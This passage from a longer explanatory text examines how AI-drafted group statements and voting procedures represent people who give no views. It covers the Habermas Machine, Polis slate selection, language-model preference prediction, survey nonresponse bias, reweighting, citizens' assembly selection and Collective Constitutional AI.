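The researchers then asked a new sample of 100 US residents how well each statement captured their own view, on a scale from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). None of these raters had entered a view for the slate, so they were absent stakeholders. For the statement assigned to them, 54 answered "exceptionally" and 30 "excellently", a total of 84 out of 100. The average rating was 5.31, and only one person gave a rating below "well".

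The assignment raises these figures, because the researchers first collected all the ratings and then assigned 20 people to each statement in whichever way produced the highest average. Across all ten statements in the survey, including five from a comparison slate, the average rating was only 2.74, below "well". The limit of 20 people per statement can also lower the figures, since some raters may have preferred a statement that was already full.

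Pairing raters with statements is a reasonable way to test a slate, because balanced justified representation also depends on finding a good assignment. But the result means that most raters could be paired with a statement that suited them, not that 84% would endorse the whole slate. It also provides very little evidence about how absent people would receive a single consensus text.

The comparison slate helps separate the effect of the assignment from that of the procedure. GPT-4o wrote it directly after reading all 100 people's answers, without using voting theory. Under the same kind of assignment, 78 raters gave one of the top two answers. Most of the success therefore seems to come from offering five different positions, based on a reasonable sample, and then matching people to them. A difference of six people in 100 is too small to show much about the more elaborate procedure.

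Fish and colleagues also looked for groups with a valid complaint, which required at least 20 members. Among the fresh raters, the largest group that would have gained from a statement on the comparison slate had five members, who wanted abortion to be illegal in all cases. The check covered only the five statements on that slate, so it cannot rule out a complaint based on a statement that nobody wrote.

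Participants who entered a view were not guaranteed a statement on the slate either. About eight of the original 100 most liked an example statement that would allow abortion in the first trimester and restrict it afterwards. The finished slate had no obvious statement for them, because they were too few to be entitled to one of its five places. Three of those places went to almost identical statements, because about 60% of participants held that view. Plain justified representation would have allowed a single statement for the majority and left room for the first-trimester position. That less proportional slate might be more useful to a small absent group, because it can cover more positions.

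The pilot cannot measure an inclusion gap, because the original participants never rated the finished statements. The fresh raters came from the same recruitment platform and met the same quotas, so their ratings are a good test of whether 100 people can represent another 100 of the same kind on a subject where the main positions are familiar. Representing people outside the sample would be harder in a local planning dispute where a few residents know something that nobody else does.

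### Statements written with little or no input

If a model can predict the main positions on a familiar subject, a sample may matter less than it seems. Boehmer and colleagues compared three ways of producing slates on three sets of drug reviews and on suggestions for improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. GPT-4o wrote one slate given only the subject and another given every contributor's text. The third came from their full procedure, which also used everyone's text.

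| Material | Subject only | All texts, one prompt | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all ratings equally common | 2.58 | 2.76 | 3.42 |
| Birth control, extreme and middle ratings | 2.77 | 3.10 | 3.87 |
| Obesity medication | 3.15 | 2.75 | 3.39 |
| Bowling Green | 2.54 | 3.06 | 3.54 |

The figures are average satisfaction scores from 1 to 6. Putting everyone's text in a single prompt raised the score in three cases and lowered it in the fourth, while the full procedure scored highest in all four. But GPT-4o also produced the scores, so no contributor confirmed them. The researchers rebalanced the drug reviews to make opinions more varied, which disadvantaged a model guessing at the general population's views.

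*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* reports a test that left out most voters' views. A language model played 100 invented people and ranked 100 statements on their behalf. Each voting rule was given rankings from only 20 of the voters, covering only 20 of the statements. The researchers then calculated ε, the smallest allowance at which no group among all 100 voters could block the winner, so lower is better. On abortion, a rule based on vetoes averaged 0.0008, the Schulze method used by the Habermas Machine averaged 0.0108, and a statement picked at random averaged 0.0609. The 80 voters left out of the veto rule's sample had almost no grounds to object to its choice. They were probably easier to represent than real people, since one model played them all.

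A model given only the subject wrote a statement that did about as well as the Schulze method, at 0.0103. But when all 100 voters were conservatives, the model's unaided statement on abortion averaged 0.2775, worse than the 0.1751 for a random choice among the voters' own statements. Showing the model 20 of the voters' statements lowered its average to 0.2313, and showing it descriptions of 20 voters lowered it to 0.1065. The veto rule, in which 20 sampled conservatives could only eliminate statements from a list of 20, averaged 0.0013.

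## Predicting votes and ratings that participants never gave

Participants in Taiwan's Polis consultation on ride-sharing submitted 197 comments, but the average participant voted on only 10.57 of them (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, 2022). A participant who voted on ten comments entered no view on the other 187. A group statement can represent that person's views on those comments only through other people's votes or a prediction.

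Polis's simplest summary lists the comments with the highest approval among the people who saw them. If 51% of participants approve of one set of comments and 49% approve of another, every comment on the list comes from the first set. To avoid this, organisers need to know which comments have the same supporters, but this is hard to tell from sparse votes.

### Why questions fixed in advance fail

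Halpern and colleagues work out how many votes it takes to choose a slate that satisfies justified representation, the condition that a large enough group with a shared favourite must have some representation on the slate. In their model, participants arrive at random and each votes on a small number of comments.

Their simplest example has a slate with two places. Half of the participants approve only of comment 1, and the other half approve of comments 2 and 3. Comment 1 has to be on the slate because its supporters are half the population and like nothing else. But all three comments have 50% approval, so the data can't distinguish comment 1 from the others unless some people vote on at least two of the three. Without those votes, a random choice of two comments leaves out comment 1 a third of the time.

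An organiser who assigns the questions before voting starts cannot know which three comments form such a trap, so must cover a large share of all pairs of comments. By Halpern and colleagues' argument, covering only about 1,070 of the 19,306 pairs among 197 comments leaves at least a one in six chance of an unfair slate, even if the whole population votes on every pair covered.

Longer slates allow traps that cannot be detected from votes on pairs. For a slate of six, Halpern and colleagues construct seven comments such that a third of voters approve of each comment and a ninth approve of both comments in any pair. Telling the comments apart requires votes on three at once. A computer search for worse traps led to their strongest result, which is that for some slate sizes the number of questions has to grow at least as fast as m¹¹, where m is the number of comments. Doubling the number of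 comments would then multiply the number of questions by 2,048. Short slates need fewer questions. For a slate of five, votes on every set of five comments are enough, though 197 comments form about 2.3 billion such sets.

The Taiwanese data set has 1,921 participants, according to Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2026). If each participant had voted on ten or eleven randomly chosen comments, only about five people would have voted on both comments in a typical pair, and in most sets of three, nobody would have voted on all three.

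### Choosing questions from earlier answers

Halpern and colleagues' solution lets earlier votes decide what later participants see. Their method starts with any slate of comments and scores it. Each participant contributes 1 point for the first comment on the slate that they approve of, half a point for the second, a third for the third, and so on, and the score is the average across participants. The software shows each newcomer the current slate together with some other comments, and estimates how much each of the other comments would add to the score. It adds the one that would raise the score most and removes the one whose removal would lower it least. It stops when no outside comment would add 1/k or more to the score of a slate of k comments.

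In the three-comment example, a slate of comments 2 and 3 scores 0.75, because half the participants contribute 1.5 points each. Votes from newcomers who see all three comments then show that comment 1 would add 0.5. This meets the threshold of 0.5, so the method swaps it in for one of the others, and the new slate scores 1. The comment left out would now add only 0.25, so the method stops with a fair slate. The software never guesses how a particular person would have voted on a comment they didn't see.

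This requires at most on the order of m × k⁶ × log k × log m participants, where m is the number of comments and k is the size of the slate. The proven bound grows only slightly faster than the number of comments, but it is still more than four billion participants for 197 comments, a slate of five, 20 votes per person and a 5% risk of failure. If only groups of twice the usual size have a claim to representation, it falls to roughly 13 million.

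In practice the method needs far less voting. Halpern and colleagues tested a version that reuses earlier votes and shows promising comments more often. They ran it on 13 Polis discussions with 87 to 1,000 voters and 31 to 1,719 comments, and each simulated participant voted on 20 comments. The slates met the fairness standard in 83% of cases. In the rest, a group might have to be up to a third larger than usual to be sure of the representation it was due. Picking the most approved comments missed the standard in 38% of cases, even with access to everyone's votes.

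Most of the votes in the Polis data used for these tests were missing, so Halpern and colleagues first filled them in with matrix factorization, which predicts a person's votes from patterns in other people's. The 83% therefore describes success on votes that were largely predictions, and real opinions may be less regular. In a live consultation, the software would collect votes from participants instead, but it would need to control which comments each participant sees. A comment submitted late might also get too few votes for the guarantee to cover it.

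### Mistaken answers and structured opinions

Lindeboom and colleagues adapt the approach to choose a slate so that as many participants as possible approve of at least one comment on it. Here too, the number of fixed questions needed grows at least with the square of the number of comments, while the number of adaptive questions grows nearly in proportion to the number of comments. The method guarantees about 63% of the best possible coverage, the highest guarantee known for any fast method.

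They also allow for wrong answers, which seem likely when people have to judge many comments in a row. If each answer has a fixed chance of being wrong, the guarantee requires roughly every participant to vote on every comment. For the Taiwanese data at a 10% error rate, each question would have to be repeated 32 times.

Lindeboom and colleagues again got much better results in simulations on 18 Polis data sets. With complete votes, a slate of eight comments covered about 80% of participants. When each person voted on only one set of 20 comments, coverage was 85% to 95% of the complete-vote level. When one answer in ten was also wrong, coverage fell to 70% to 80% of that level, but having each person vote on five sets raised it to between 85% and 95%. The researchers also had to fill in missing votes in the Polis data artificially before running these tests.

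High coverage can still leave a small group out. One method from Lindeboom and colleagues repeatedly adds the comment that covers the most people not yet covered, so a 2% group gets a place only when no other comment would cover more of them. The researchers also show that organisers can impose quotas, such as a minimum number of comments from members of a demographic group. A quota could reserve a place for people the method would otherwise leave out, if one of them has written a comment.

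When opinions have a known structure, a single answer can reveal how a person would vote on many projects. *Multiwinner Voting with Spatial Preferences under Incomplete Information* (Springham, Elkind and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every project has a position on a few issues and that each person approves of the projects within a certain range on each issue. One of its questions is whether a person would reject every project more economically focused than a given one, and a yes rules out all of those projects. With two issues and 1,000 projects, at most 40 such questions identify every project a person approves of.

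In a large enough electorate, the average number of questions per person in Springham and colleagues' method doesn't depend on the number of proposals. *Multiwinner Voting with Interval Preferences under Incomplete Information* (2025) had reached a similar result for a single issue, with a weaker fairness guarantee. Springham and colleagues' software checks its proposed slate against everyone's answers, and if it can't confirm that the slate is fair, it asks everyone every question.

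The votes it fills in follow logically from what people said, as long as their opinions have this shape. That is a strong assumption for free-text comments, which have no positions on a scale until a person or a model assigns them.

### Predicting ratings with a language model

A language model can predict a vote on any text, including a draft that did not exist when people answered. Fish and colleagues tested their preference predictor on the 100 participants in the abortion pilot. They gave GPT-4o each person's written answers, explanations and ratings of four of the five example statements, then asked it to predict the fifth rating. They repeated this for every participant and every statement, making 500 predictions in all. The model assigned a probability to each point on the scale from 0 to 6, and the researchers used the probability-weighted average rating as the prediction.

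The predictions were off by 0.93 points on average, but the order of the ratings matters more than their exact values because the procedure uses only the order. Among pairs of predictions with different true ratings, the model put 86.7% in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. A model could score well just by recognising popular statements or generous raters, so Fish and colleagues also tested pairs in which two people had rated the same statement, where the model got 83.3% right, and pairs in which one person had rated two statements, where it got 87.4% right.

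This is good performance, but the conditions were favourable. Participants spent a median of 26 minutes on the survey and wrote between 124 and 1,324 words. The five example statements also took clearly different positions, whereas a drafting system often has to choose between candidates that differ by only a phrase. Participants never rated the statements that GPT-4o wrote from their answers, so nobody knows how accurate its predictions were for those statements. Those predictions were probably somewhat too high, since a system that picks the draft with the highest predicted ratings will tend to pick one whose ratings it has overestimated.

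Prediction is much harder when a person's earlier answers concern other subjects. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave language models each person's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, economic preferences and other matters. They compared the models' answers with the same people's real answers in 19 new studies. Across people, the correlation between predicted and real answers averaged only about 0.20. If the answers followed a normal distribution, the models would put two people in the right order about 56% of the time.

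On a measure of closeness where 1 is perfect, predictions from the full set of answers scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for predictions from 14 demographic facts alone and 0.629 for random answers. The full set raised the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197. But a long record of someone's answers is evidently little help in predicting their view on a new subject unless some of those answers bear on it.

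Policy proposals are a middle case, because one political preference often helps predict another. Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), used data from 267 Brazilians who compared pairs of proposals from the two main candidates' programmes in the 2022 presidential election. The 67 proposals form 2,211 pairs, and participants made 8,719 choices between them, about 33 each. Gudiño-Rosero trained language models on data from half of the participants and tested them on the other half, giving the models only facts such as age, education and political leaning about each person in the test group.

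The four models with published overall figures predicted between 69% and 77% of these choices correctly. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models did better than a rule that assumed people always side with the candidate who matches their politics. They also correctly predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which that rule cannot predict, so their accuracy did not come from party loyalty alone.

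Totals for the whole group were more reliable. A random sample of 5%, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in how often all 267 participants chose each proposal. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining participants raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points. Gains were larger when the model predicted further choices for people already in the sample, perhaps because a person's own choices are more informative than their demographics.

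That last result is encouraging for participants who leave most questions unanswered. But a total can be accurate even when individual predictions are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The predictions also sometimes changed when the two proposals swapped places in the prompt. These experiments date from 2024 and used models such as GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2, so current models might well do better.

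### How a prompt fills in silence

A preference predictor at least produces a number that somebody can compare with a real answer, whereas the generator produces no such number when it fills a gap in what people said.

Fish and colleagues prompt GPT-4o to write a paragraph that every user on a list would agree with. If most users agree on a point and others "don't express a strong opinion" on it, the model should still include the point "if it's reasonable to assume that those users would also agree". A later reminder in the prompt omits this condition, so that the model should include agreed points even if some users have no strong opinion on them. The prompt also bans phrases such as "opinions vary", because the paragraph has to read like one imaginary person's answer. Readers therefore cannot tell which points everyone raised and which some people never mentioned.

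The system itself may make some participants appear to have no view on an issue. GPT-4o drafts from summaries of what people wrote, and these omit the explanations people gave for their ratings. An objection that a participant raised only in an explanation would therefore be missing from the summaries. The predictor does receive the explanations, so a low predicted rating might still keep the draft off the slate.

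GPT-4o wrote the fifth statement on the abortion slate from the summaries of ten participants, and the procedure then assigned it to the 20 who were still unrepresented. The statement calls for "robust educational efforts to prevent unwanted pregnancies", although none of the survey's open questions asked about education. Some of the 20 may have brought up education themselves, and most may well agree with the statement. But it was written without the answers of at least ten of them, and their agreement with it was predicted.

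Predicting a view that a participant never gave is sound when it follows from something they did say. Someone who wrote that abortion should be legal in all circumstances has in effect said that it should be legal after rape. But if the same person said nothing about public funding for clinics, a model that assumes they support it is relying on what similar people tend to think, which is a much weaker basis for attributing a view to them.

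A person's silence on a subject means very little if nobody asked about it. But if they were free to raise it and didn't, they may have doubts or be reluctant to voice an unpopular view. Suppose 60 people in a group of 100 favour a measure and 40 oppose it. Half of the supporters mention it, but only five of the opponents do, so 86% of the 35 who speak up are in favour. Of the 65 who say nothing, 35 are against it, so assuming that they support it too would be wrong for more than half of them.

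The more people a group statement assumes will agree, the more likely it is to be wrong about at least one of them, even if each assumption is well founded. If four members of a group of ten are silent on a point, and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all four agree is only 66%. With eight silent members in a larger group, it is 43%.

The two possible mistakes also do different harm. Leaving out a point that everyone would have accepted makes the text slightly less complete. Including one that a silent member rejects treats their silence as consent and attributes to them a position they oppose. A draft could avoid this by stating that six members supported the point and four did not mention it. Otherwise, the silent members need a chance to object, as they have in the Habermas Machine's critique round but did not have in the abortion pilot.

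### When predictions are better for some people than for others

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues compare the preference predictor to voting. If a confusing ballot makes it hard for some voters to record their choice, the result may be unjust even if officials count every ballot correctly. Similarly, if the predictor is less accurate for some participants, their votes are less effective. They are particularly concerned about people who struggle to put their views into words and people who communicate most naturally in non-standard English or another language. They cite evidence that language models may predict these people's preferences less accurately, but do not measure the difference in the Habermas Machine.

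Other studies have found related differences in accuracy between groups. All six models that Gudiño-Rosero tested predicted the choices of liberals better than those of conservatives and centrists, and the choices of college-educated participants better than those of people without a degree. These gaps remained even after Gudiño-Rosero balanced the number of people from each group in the training data. Peng and colleagues found higher accuracy for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views.

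Uneven accuracy can change which draft wins, even when everyone has entered their views and the software counts every ballot equally. Suppose three members of a group of five prefer draft Y and two prefer draft X. If the predictor gets each person's preference right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, Y wins the simulated election 78% of the time. If accuracy falls to 60% for Y's three supporters and stays at 90% for the other two members, Y wins only 30% of the time, although a majority still prefers it.

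A larger model will not necessarily solve this. In the 2024 research, the Habermas Machine's small, already dated predictor outperformed a much larger general-purpose model because the researchers had trained it on real participants' rankings. Tessler and colleagues therefore emphasise training data that covers a wide range of people and ways of writing. They also suggest that the software account for the uncertainty in each prediction instead of treating every best guess as a firm vote. That prevents false confidence, but it can't recover a preference the model failed to detect.

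Tessler and colleagues also suggest exploring two ways of going back to the participants, though they have tested neither. The system could ask someone a clarifying question when it is unsure what they would prefer, much as Halpern and colleagues' method uses uncertainty to decide what to ask next. This helps only if the system detects its uncertainty, and a model that confidently misreads a dialect would not ask. The system could also show people their predicted rankings and let them correct mistakes, including those the model was confident about. But checking a ranking of sixteen similar paragraphs is hard work, probably hardest for the people who found it difficult to express their views.

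Fish and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't depend on the predictor. In high-stakes uses, participants would vote on the slate alongside statements by other participants. Organisers would adopt the slate only if these real votes revealed no group with a valid complaint in favour of a participant's statement. The check would require participants to vote on many statements, and if there were hundreds, most of those votes would be missing too.

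## When the people who stay away differ from those who take part

Suppose a council invites everyone in a town to comment on a proposal. Three in ten people respond, and 80% of them are in favour. Among the seven in ten who stay silent, only 40% are in favour. The supporters who responded make up 24% of the town (0.3 × 0.8), and the silent supporters make up another 28% (0.7 × 0.4). Support across the whole town is therefore 52%, but the council sees 80% because it only has the responses.

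Absence is patterned when it is linked to the views people hold. When a random sample misses people by chance, the error can fall in either direction and tends to shrink as the sample grows. Patterned absence pushes the result in one direction, and adding more responses with the same pattern does not reduce the error.

Statisticians call answers "missing at random" if respondents hold the same views, on average, as non-respondents who match them on everything the organisers have recorded. The name is misleading, because response rates may differ greatly between groups. If few young people reply, their answers are missing at random as long as those few think like other young people. The council cannot check this from the responses, because it would need the views of the people who stayed silent.

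*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that pollsters usually make this assumption, although recent US election polls commonly have response rates below 2%. The paper also describes an analysis that assumes nothing about the people who did not respond. In the town, the silent 70% might all oppose the proposal or all support it, so true support could be anywhere from 24% to 94%. At a 2% response rate, the range would be 1.6% to 99.6%. Such wide ranges are of little use for making decisions, but they show how much the headline figure depends on a guess about the people who did not respond.

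### Why more participants do not cure it

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared survey estimates of how many US adults had had a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine with official counts. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the rate by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses was 14 points too high, and an Axios-Ipsos poll with about 1,000 was off by 4.2 points.

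Bradley and colleagues break the error of a survey average into three factors:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the population size, n is the number of people who answered, σ is the spread of views in the population, and ρ is the correlation between answering and holding the view in question. In the town, ρ is about 0.37, the square root is 1.53 and σ is 0.50, which gives the error of 28 points. By the same method, if the town has 10,000 residents, its 3,000 responses are about as accurate as a random sample of three people.

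A much weaker correlation can cause a similar error in a large population. The Facebook survey reached about one in a thousand of the 255 million US adults, so the square root was about 32. A correlation of roughly 0.01 between answering and being vaccinated was enough to cause an error of 17 points.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to this work, accepts that size does not guarantee accuracy, but objects that the correlation is a poor measure of a survey's quality because sources of error other than who took part also affect it. Whatever the cause, the estimate was still wrong by 17 points. The problem also occurred in Germany, where 29 of 34 surveys in *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* differed significantly from the true vaccination rate among people aged 18 to 59, and 24 of those were too high.

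More responses help if they come from people who would otherwise have stayed silent. If the council persuaded a random three-sevenths of its silent residents to reply, the response rate would double to 60% and observed support would fall from 80% to 60%, much closer to the true figure. Another round of advertising to the kind of people who have already replied would change observed support very little.

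### How a drafted statement can hide the problem

A poll of 3,000 people with 80% in favour would normally have a margin of error of about 1.4 points. That margin accounts only for chance, so it would be badly misleading here, but a reader who sees a percentage and a sample size can at least ask who the 3,000 were. A sentence such as "Residents support the proposal, provided that traffic is kept away from the school" has no margin of error, and a language model can write it just as fluently from the views of three-tenths of the town as from the views of everyone.

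Missing views could change the draft substantially. If a draft weighted opponents by their share of the entered views, as the Habermas Machine's first drafts roughly did, the town's opponents would have a weight of 0.20. The draft would score 0.60 on a scale from −1 (against) to +1 (in favour), a clear endorsement. If everyone had entered their views, opponents would have a weight of 0.48 and the draft would score 0.04, close to neutral.

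### Who stays away

Climate Assembly UK, a citizens' panel that met in 2020, shows how much the people who stay away can differ in opinion from those who volunteer. Its organisers wrote to 30,000 households, with an estimated 60,000 eligible people, and 1,715 volunteered for 110 places. According to *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), only four of the volunteers were "not at all concerned" about climate change. People with that view would have made up about 100 of the volunteers and 6.5 of the seats if represented in proportion to their share of the population, so even a panel that seated all four would have had too few.

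The use of AI may itself keep some people away. In February 2025, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch showed 1,850 people in Germany descriptions of tasks in a public deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts (*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, 2025). They attributed each task at random to an AI system or to humans, and asked people how interested they would be in taking part. Interest averaged 0.30 points lower for the AI versions, a small drop of about 15% of the standard deviation of the answers. The gap widened by 0.13 points with each extra point on a scale of how risky people consider AI, while people who saw large benefits in AI showed little or no reluctance.

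Respondents were especially wary of using AI to summarise content and combine opinions, which is what a drafting system does. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also point out that this divide does not follow familiar ones such as education, so a panel that matches the population on education could still have too few AI sceptics. They measured stated interest, not attendance, and people might warm to such a system once they had used it. But approval ratings from its users leave out anyone the idea put off beforehand.

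### Stratified selection of panels

Organisers of citizens' assemblies try to correct for uneven volunteering when they choose the panel. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes how organisers first invite thousands of people at random. Typically 2% to 5% volunteer, with groups such as college graduates overrepresented. An algorithm then draws the panel at random from the volunteers, subject to quotas on traits such as gender, age and education. For example, a panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women.

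Older algorithms met the quotas but gave some volunteers almost no chance of a place. In one pool of 1,727 people for 110 places, the average chance was 6.4%, yet at least one person's chance was at most 0.03%. The 2021 paper introduced LEXIMIN, an algorithm that makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. In that pool, it raised the lowest chance to 2.6%. A newer method, in *Maximally Random Sortition*, instead makes the choice of panel as random as the quotas allow.

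These algorithms are fair to volunteers but cannot help the 95% or more of invited people who never reply. Quotas make the panel's opinions representative only if volunteers think like non-volunteers with the same traits. Organisers can rely less on that assumption by setting a quota on opinion itself, and Climate Assembly UK recorded people's level of concern about climate change. An opinion quota requires a reliable figure for how common each opinion is in the whole population, and enough volunteers who hold each one. At the assembly's response rate, organisers would have had to invite about 105,000 people to find seven unconcerned volunteers. Those seven might still have been unusual among unconcerned people, since they were willing to give up their time to discuss a subject that didn't worry them.

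Quotas on single traits can also miss combinations. A panel of 40 can meet quotas of 20 women and 20 people under 40 even if every woman on it is over 40. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026) reports a similar warning from an EU-funded project about people who belong to several marginalised groups at once. The project recommends practical support such as childcare, transport and digital training. This support could reduce patterned absence by bringing in people who would otherwise have refused, which no selection algorithm can do.

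### Reweighting and poststratification

Reweighting counts some people's answers more heavily to make up for others like them who are missing. It works perfectly in the following version of the town, which has 1,000 residents.

| Group | Residents | Responses | Support among respondents | Support in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 400 | 225 | 100% | 100% |
| Tenants | 600 | 75 | 20% | 20% |
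| Everyone | 1,000 | 300 | 80% | 52% |

Each homeowner's response represents about 1.8 residents and each tenant's represents eight. Weighting the responses accordingly gives 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 20% = 52%, the true figure. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because 60% of the weight falls on just 75 tenants. By the standard formula for unequal weights, the 300 responses give about as much precision as 181 equally weighted ones.

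Now suppose that 80% of responding homeowners and 80% of responding tenants are in favour, while true support is still 52%. Any weighting of the two groups gives 80%. Within each group, the people who stayed away differ from the respondents, so the answers are not missing at random, and the difference cannot be detected from housing status.

Flanigan and colleagues' 2020 method for selecting panels estimates how likely each volunteer was to volunteer, then gives each a chance of a seat in inverse proportion to that likelihood. If 1% of one group volunteer and 5% of another do, a volunteer from the first group gets five times the chance of a seat. Organisers know nothing about the people who refused, so the researchers compared the Climate Assembly UK volunteers with a general survey of 1,915 people. They estimated that highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people were more likely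 to volunteer. The method assumes that these recorded traits determine the chance of volunteering and that nobody's chance is zero.

Regression with poststratification extends reweighting to many small groups. As Marbach (2026) describes in *Bounding MrP*, a statistical model first estimates the average opinion in each subgroup, such as female graduates aged 25 to 34 in a particular county. When few people in a subgroup answered, the model also uses answers from similar subgroups. The researcher then averages these estimates, weighting each by the subgroup's share of the population in the census. The method has corrected heavily skewed samples in election forecasting, but it needs data on traits that strongly predict the opinion being measured, as *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) explains. Marbach notes that censuses rarely record the strongest predictors, such as the party a person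 identifies with.

The remaining error can be large. In a recent test on US elections, *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data*, Metrick and Wang (2026) applied the method to a survey with more than 20,000 confirmed voters in each of two presidential elections. Their model included age, gender, race, education, region, and how each state and district had voted in the previous election. It still underestimated the Republican share of the vote by 16 to 18 percentage points on average across 436 congressional districts. In 2020, the odds of a Republican voter appearing in the sample were about 0.6 times those of a Democratic voter. The survey's own weights, which the estimate did not use, would have accounted for about 62% of that imbalance.

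Metrick and Wang then measured the error against the 2020 results and used it to correct the 2024 estimates. The corrected 95% ranges contained the true result in 98.2% of districts. But this correction requires a known outcome from a similar vote, which a council consulting on a new bypass seldom has.

Bradley and colleagues conclude that careful recruitment may therefore matter at least as much as weighting. The Census Bureau's vaccine survey weighted its answers by education and race and was still off by more than ten points. Ipsos recruited its panel by post and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none at home. Even when the researchers reweighted one of its polls using only age and gender, the estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period.

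### Why weights suit votes better than text

Giving a vote a weight of eight means counting it eight times. Polis could use weighted totals in its formulas, and the Habermas Machine could weight the ballots in its simulated election. A written opinion can't be multiplied in the same way. An organiser could paste a tenant's opinion into the prompt eight times, or tell the model to give it extra emphasis, but neither guarantees eight times the influence on the draft. The model might treat the copies as one point, or repeat that tenant's personal circumstances as if they were typical of all tenants. Weighting the ballots alone is more predictable, but it affects only which existing draft wins.

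Weighting also cannot recover an argument that nobody made. Suppose some tenants fear that the proposal will lead landlords to evict them, and are too worried about their landlords to respond. The 75 tenants who do respond write about parking and noise. Giving their texts more weight adds more about parking and noise to the statement, but nothing about eviction. An estimate of how many tenants are opposed may be enough for a vote, but a group statement also has to give their reasons, which the estimate does not include. Simulated members of the missing group might suggest some reasons, though these would be a model's guesses.

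### Collective Constitutional AI

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), one of the best-known attempts to turn public input into a group text, illustrates several of these problems. The researchers, mainly from the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, asked members of the US public to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a language model. People rather than a model edited the final text, but the researchers chose its contents from votes on Polis, so who stayed away matters in much the same way.

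A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population on age, gender, income and geography, but it could not match them on race. People could take part only if they had discussed generative AI or ChatGPT with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. Huang and colleagues added these two screening questions because pilot runs without them had attracted more spam and low-quality submissions. They assumed the screen would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023.

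That only weakly supports the assumption, because many people who have heard of a product have neither read about it nor discussed it recently. A 70-year-old who passed the screen helped the sample match the population on age, but may have had little in common with 70-year-olds who never talk about AI. Reweighting could not account for the people who failed the screen, because the sample contained none of them. AI systems used by employers, banks or public services may still affect them.

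Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation. The software sorted the voters into two opinion clusters. Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, the Polis score that multiplies together the estimated chance of agreement in each cluster. They took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. The cut-off score was 0.723.

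The multiplication gives each cluster that took part something close to a veto. An absent cluster contributes no number to the product, which has the same effect as entering it with 100% agreement on every statement. In an invented example, clusters A and B took part and cluster C did not:

| Statement | Agreement in A | Agreement in B | Score from A and B | Agreement in C | Score from all three |
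|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 85% | 0.77 | 30% | 0.23 |
| Q | 85% | 84% | 0.71 | 90% | 0.64 |

With only A and B voting, P passes the cut-off and Q narrowly fails. If C had voted, Q would have ranked far above P. If only a few members of C had voted, the result might not have changed, because the software could have placed them in A or B, where the majority would have outvoted them.

Nobody knows whether a cluster like C exists among the people who failed the screen. If those people hold a similar range of views to the participants, their absence did little harm. Huang and colleagues found broad agreement on most statements and suggest that public input of this kind could "transcend partisan divides". Their evidence covers people who already follow AI, and agreement might be lower among everyone else. They did not break the votes down by demographic group, partly to protect privacy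 and partly to avoid claiming to speak for particular groups. They also caution against treating the result as the will of the US public.

Participants can also consider the needs of people who may not be taking part. The public's constitution included a principle about being accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities, while Anthropic's had no specific focus on accessibility. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias on all nine social dimensions in a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The paper doesn't report how many participants had a disability, so the principle may reflect disabled participants' votes, other people's goodwill or both.

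### Who took part in the Habermas Machine experiments

People can also be missing from the Habermas Machine's training data, which shapes how the system drafts statements and predicts preferences for every later group.

Tessler and colleagues report in their 2026 paper that the crowdsourced training sample of 2,110 people in the UK had too few people over 65 but was otherwise reasonably close to the population in its demographics. They also report that the system performed about as well with the later, demographically representative UK sample. They take this as a sign that it can tolerate some imbalance in its training data, but call for targeted tests on particular groups.

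Those tests are needed because a good average can hide a poor result for one group. If a fifth of participants were over 65 and their agreement with the statements were half a point lower than it should be, the overall average would fall by only 0.1 points. Even in the representative sample, a 70-year-old who joins online experiments probably differs from one who rarely goes online, and may well have different views on closing bank branches or moving public services online.

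## AI agents that act for a particular absent person

A digital representative is an AI agent built from one person's own data to act for that person in a group process, for example by writing their critique of a draft while they are at work. It might supply the objection that an absent tenant would have written. Weighting cannot do this, though it can make a few tenants' votes count for many.

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose judging such an agent by whether the group's outcome has the same expected value when the agent takes the person's place. This differs from the more obvious test of whether the agent writes what the person would have written.

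### Matching the outcome instead of the words

Jarrett and colleagues consider exact copying both too strong and too weak as a standard. It is too strong because much of what people write makes no difference to the result. If someone would have written "this costs too much" and the agent writes "we can't afford this", both will probably have the same effect on the next draft. The standard is also too weak because it checks each message separately. A small error in one message can alter the next draft, which alters what everyone writes in response, so errors can build up over several steps.

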